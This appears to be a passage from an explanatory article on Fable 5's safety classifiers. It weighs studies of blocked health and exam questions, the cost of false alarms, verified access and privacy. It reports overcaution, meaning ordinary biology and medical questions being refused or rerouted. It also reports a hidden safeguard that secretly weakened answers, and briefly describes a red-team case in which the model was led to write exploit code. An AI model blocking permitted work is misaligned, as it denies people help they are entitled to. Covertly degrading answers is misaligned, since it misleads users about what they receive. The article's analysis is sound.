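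### Under 5% of sessions, or half of health questions?

Anthropic said at launch that fallbacks affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, found a far higher rate for medical questions. They entered 500 questions from a collection of consumer health searches into Fable 5 between June 9 and 12. The model sent 243 (48.6%) to the fallback model and cut off another 21 answers midway.

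Both rates can be right. If one session in twenty were about health and half of those fell back, those fallbacks would add only about 2.5 percentage points to the overall rate. The 5% is also a flag rate, so it includes requests that Anthropic meant to catch. An individual user can infer little from it, because the fallbacks are concentrated in certain kinds of questions. In the health study, Fable 5 rerouted 32 of 36 questions about cancer, but only 1 of 55 about diagnosis or treatment. It rerouted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" and answered the same question about high blood pressure.

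Adiniaev and colleagues took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which overrepresents some types, though adjusting for this hardly changed the result. They asked each question once and didn't have experts confirm that every question was harmless. They also didn't record the fallback model's answers, so the 48.6% is a rate of rerouting, and we don't know how many people went without a useful answer.

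A smaller independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120:

| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
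| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The test shows that the classifiers blocked a lot of ordinary science, including a question about natural selection in giraffes. However, the 36% figure would have been lower with more mathematics questions and higher with more biology questions. Fable 5 also blocked school biology more often than virology, but with only 15 questions on each, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal.

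The zero for computer security is weak evidence too. The test used only the first 15 questions in each subject, so by the rule of three, the true rate for such computer security questions could be up to about 20%. Exam questions are also unlike the coding tasks that users complained about, and the test ran them through one program, Claude Code, at one point in time. It did not measure the share of real traffic that Fable 5 blocked or how many attacks the classifiers caught.

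### Routing to another model

A fallback does a user less harm than a refusal does. If it does a tenth as much harm, the operator can accept ten times as many false alarms for each extra attack stopped. The fallback model answered all 120 exam questions, so a student using the app would have lost little.

In Claude Code, the exam questions produced an error instead of a fallback, which was more disruptive because, according to the test, one such error can halt a larger automated task. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that researchers comparing models had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that Anthropic also charges users for certain blocked requests, including those that the biology classifier stops, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

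Telling users about the switch also matters. At launch, a separate safeguard secretly weakened Fable 5's answers on advanced AI development. Anthropic estimated that this would affect only 0.03% of traffic, but researchers accused the company of sabotage, and within days Anthropic made the safeguard visible. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, while an invisible one can target requests more narrowly and cause very few false positives. Anthropic now calls its choice "the wrong tradeoff". The low false-positive rate didn't make up for the fact that users couldn't tell whether they had received the model's best answer.

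Anthropic later reduced the false alarms. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a classifier retrained in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users of Fable 5.1, released in September, could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

A developer can reduce fallbacks by raising the threshold, which moves along the same ROC curve and misses more attacks, or by building a better classifier, which has a better curve. Anthropic says the new classifier distinguishes harmless from risky biology more accurately and still generally triggers on risky biology. Anthropic doesn't give a miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% drop in fallbacks came from a better classifier and how much from a higher threshold.

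### Three positions

One argument for accepting many false alarms is the size of the possible loss. Anthropic thinks Fable 5 could significantly help someone build a biological weapon, and that skilled attackers know how to make their work look like ordinary research. Suppose one missed request in 10,000 contributes to a disaster costing $1 billion. Each miss then costs $100,000 on average, so at $5 per false alarm the operator should accept up to 20,000 false alarms per attack found. Even the lowest threshold in the table, f = 0.5%, would be worthwhile. A wide safety margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because one that gets slightly past the classifier may reach only requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic also says that without the broad classifiers it would have had to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

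The answer depends heavily on the figure of one in 10,000, which nobody has measured. If the figure were one in 100,000, the service should keep its current threshold. The same argument would justify blocking everything if the imagined loss were large enough.

False alarms are certain to harm legitimate users, and the harm falls repeatedly on the same people, such as patients, biologists and security staff. A false alarm that delays medical research can also lead to deaths. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

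A missed request also doesn't always give an attacker something new. In June, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that this flags more harmless coding. C_miss should include only harm the attacker couldn't have done with other tools, which in this case seems to have been very little.

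Privacy is another reason to limit false alerts. The classifiers scan a user's files, memory and search results as well as the latest message, and all Fable 5 users had to agree to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. At a service where people review alerts, doubling the false alerts doubles the number of innocent conversations that strangers may read.

Verified access could reduce this conflict, because the best threshold depends on the base rate, which differs between users. Suppose verified biologists cause 4,000 of the invented service's 10,000 daily false alerts but send only one attack every 100 days. Reviewing their alerts costs $8,000 a day, or nearly $900,000 per attack found, compared with about $135 per attack found for everyone else. A much higher threshold for the biologists would save 40% of the review work and miss almost no additional attacks.

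Anthropic already treats some users differently from others. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes one verification programme for defensive security work and another for life-science organisations, and says the company also considers an account's "trust signals" when trying to reduce false positives. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, by contrast, describes more sensitive filters for users who repeatedly break the rules.

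The low base rate among verified users may not last once attackers know that these accounts have looser safeguards. If 10 of the service's 100 daily attacks moved to stolen or dishonestly obtained biologist accounts, reviewing those accounts' alerts would cost only about $890 per attack found. Verification also requires people to give up some privacy, and it may exclude students, independent researchers and small laboratories that can't prove an affiliation. The operator would still need to monitor verified accounts and choose a threshold for everyone who can't or won't verify.

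### Facts and values

Much of the dispute is about facts. Anthropic or an outside tester could measure how many harmful requests the June and August classifiers each miss, how often the fallback model gives an equally good answer, and how much Fable 5 adds to what attackers can get elsewhere. How many people would try to build a weapon and how often someone would misuse a verified account are also factual questions, but they are harder to answer.

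People could agree on all of these answers and still choose different thresholds. They may disagree about how much certain harm to thousands of innocent users is acceptable to prevent a small chance of mass deaths, whether a company may impose that harm on people who never agreed to it, and how much privacy someone should have to give up for better access. The ratio C_miss / C_false combines estimates of damage with judgements about whose losses count, so an operator that publishes its ratio should explain how much of it comes from each.
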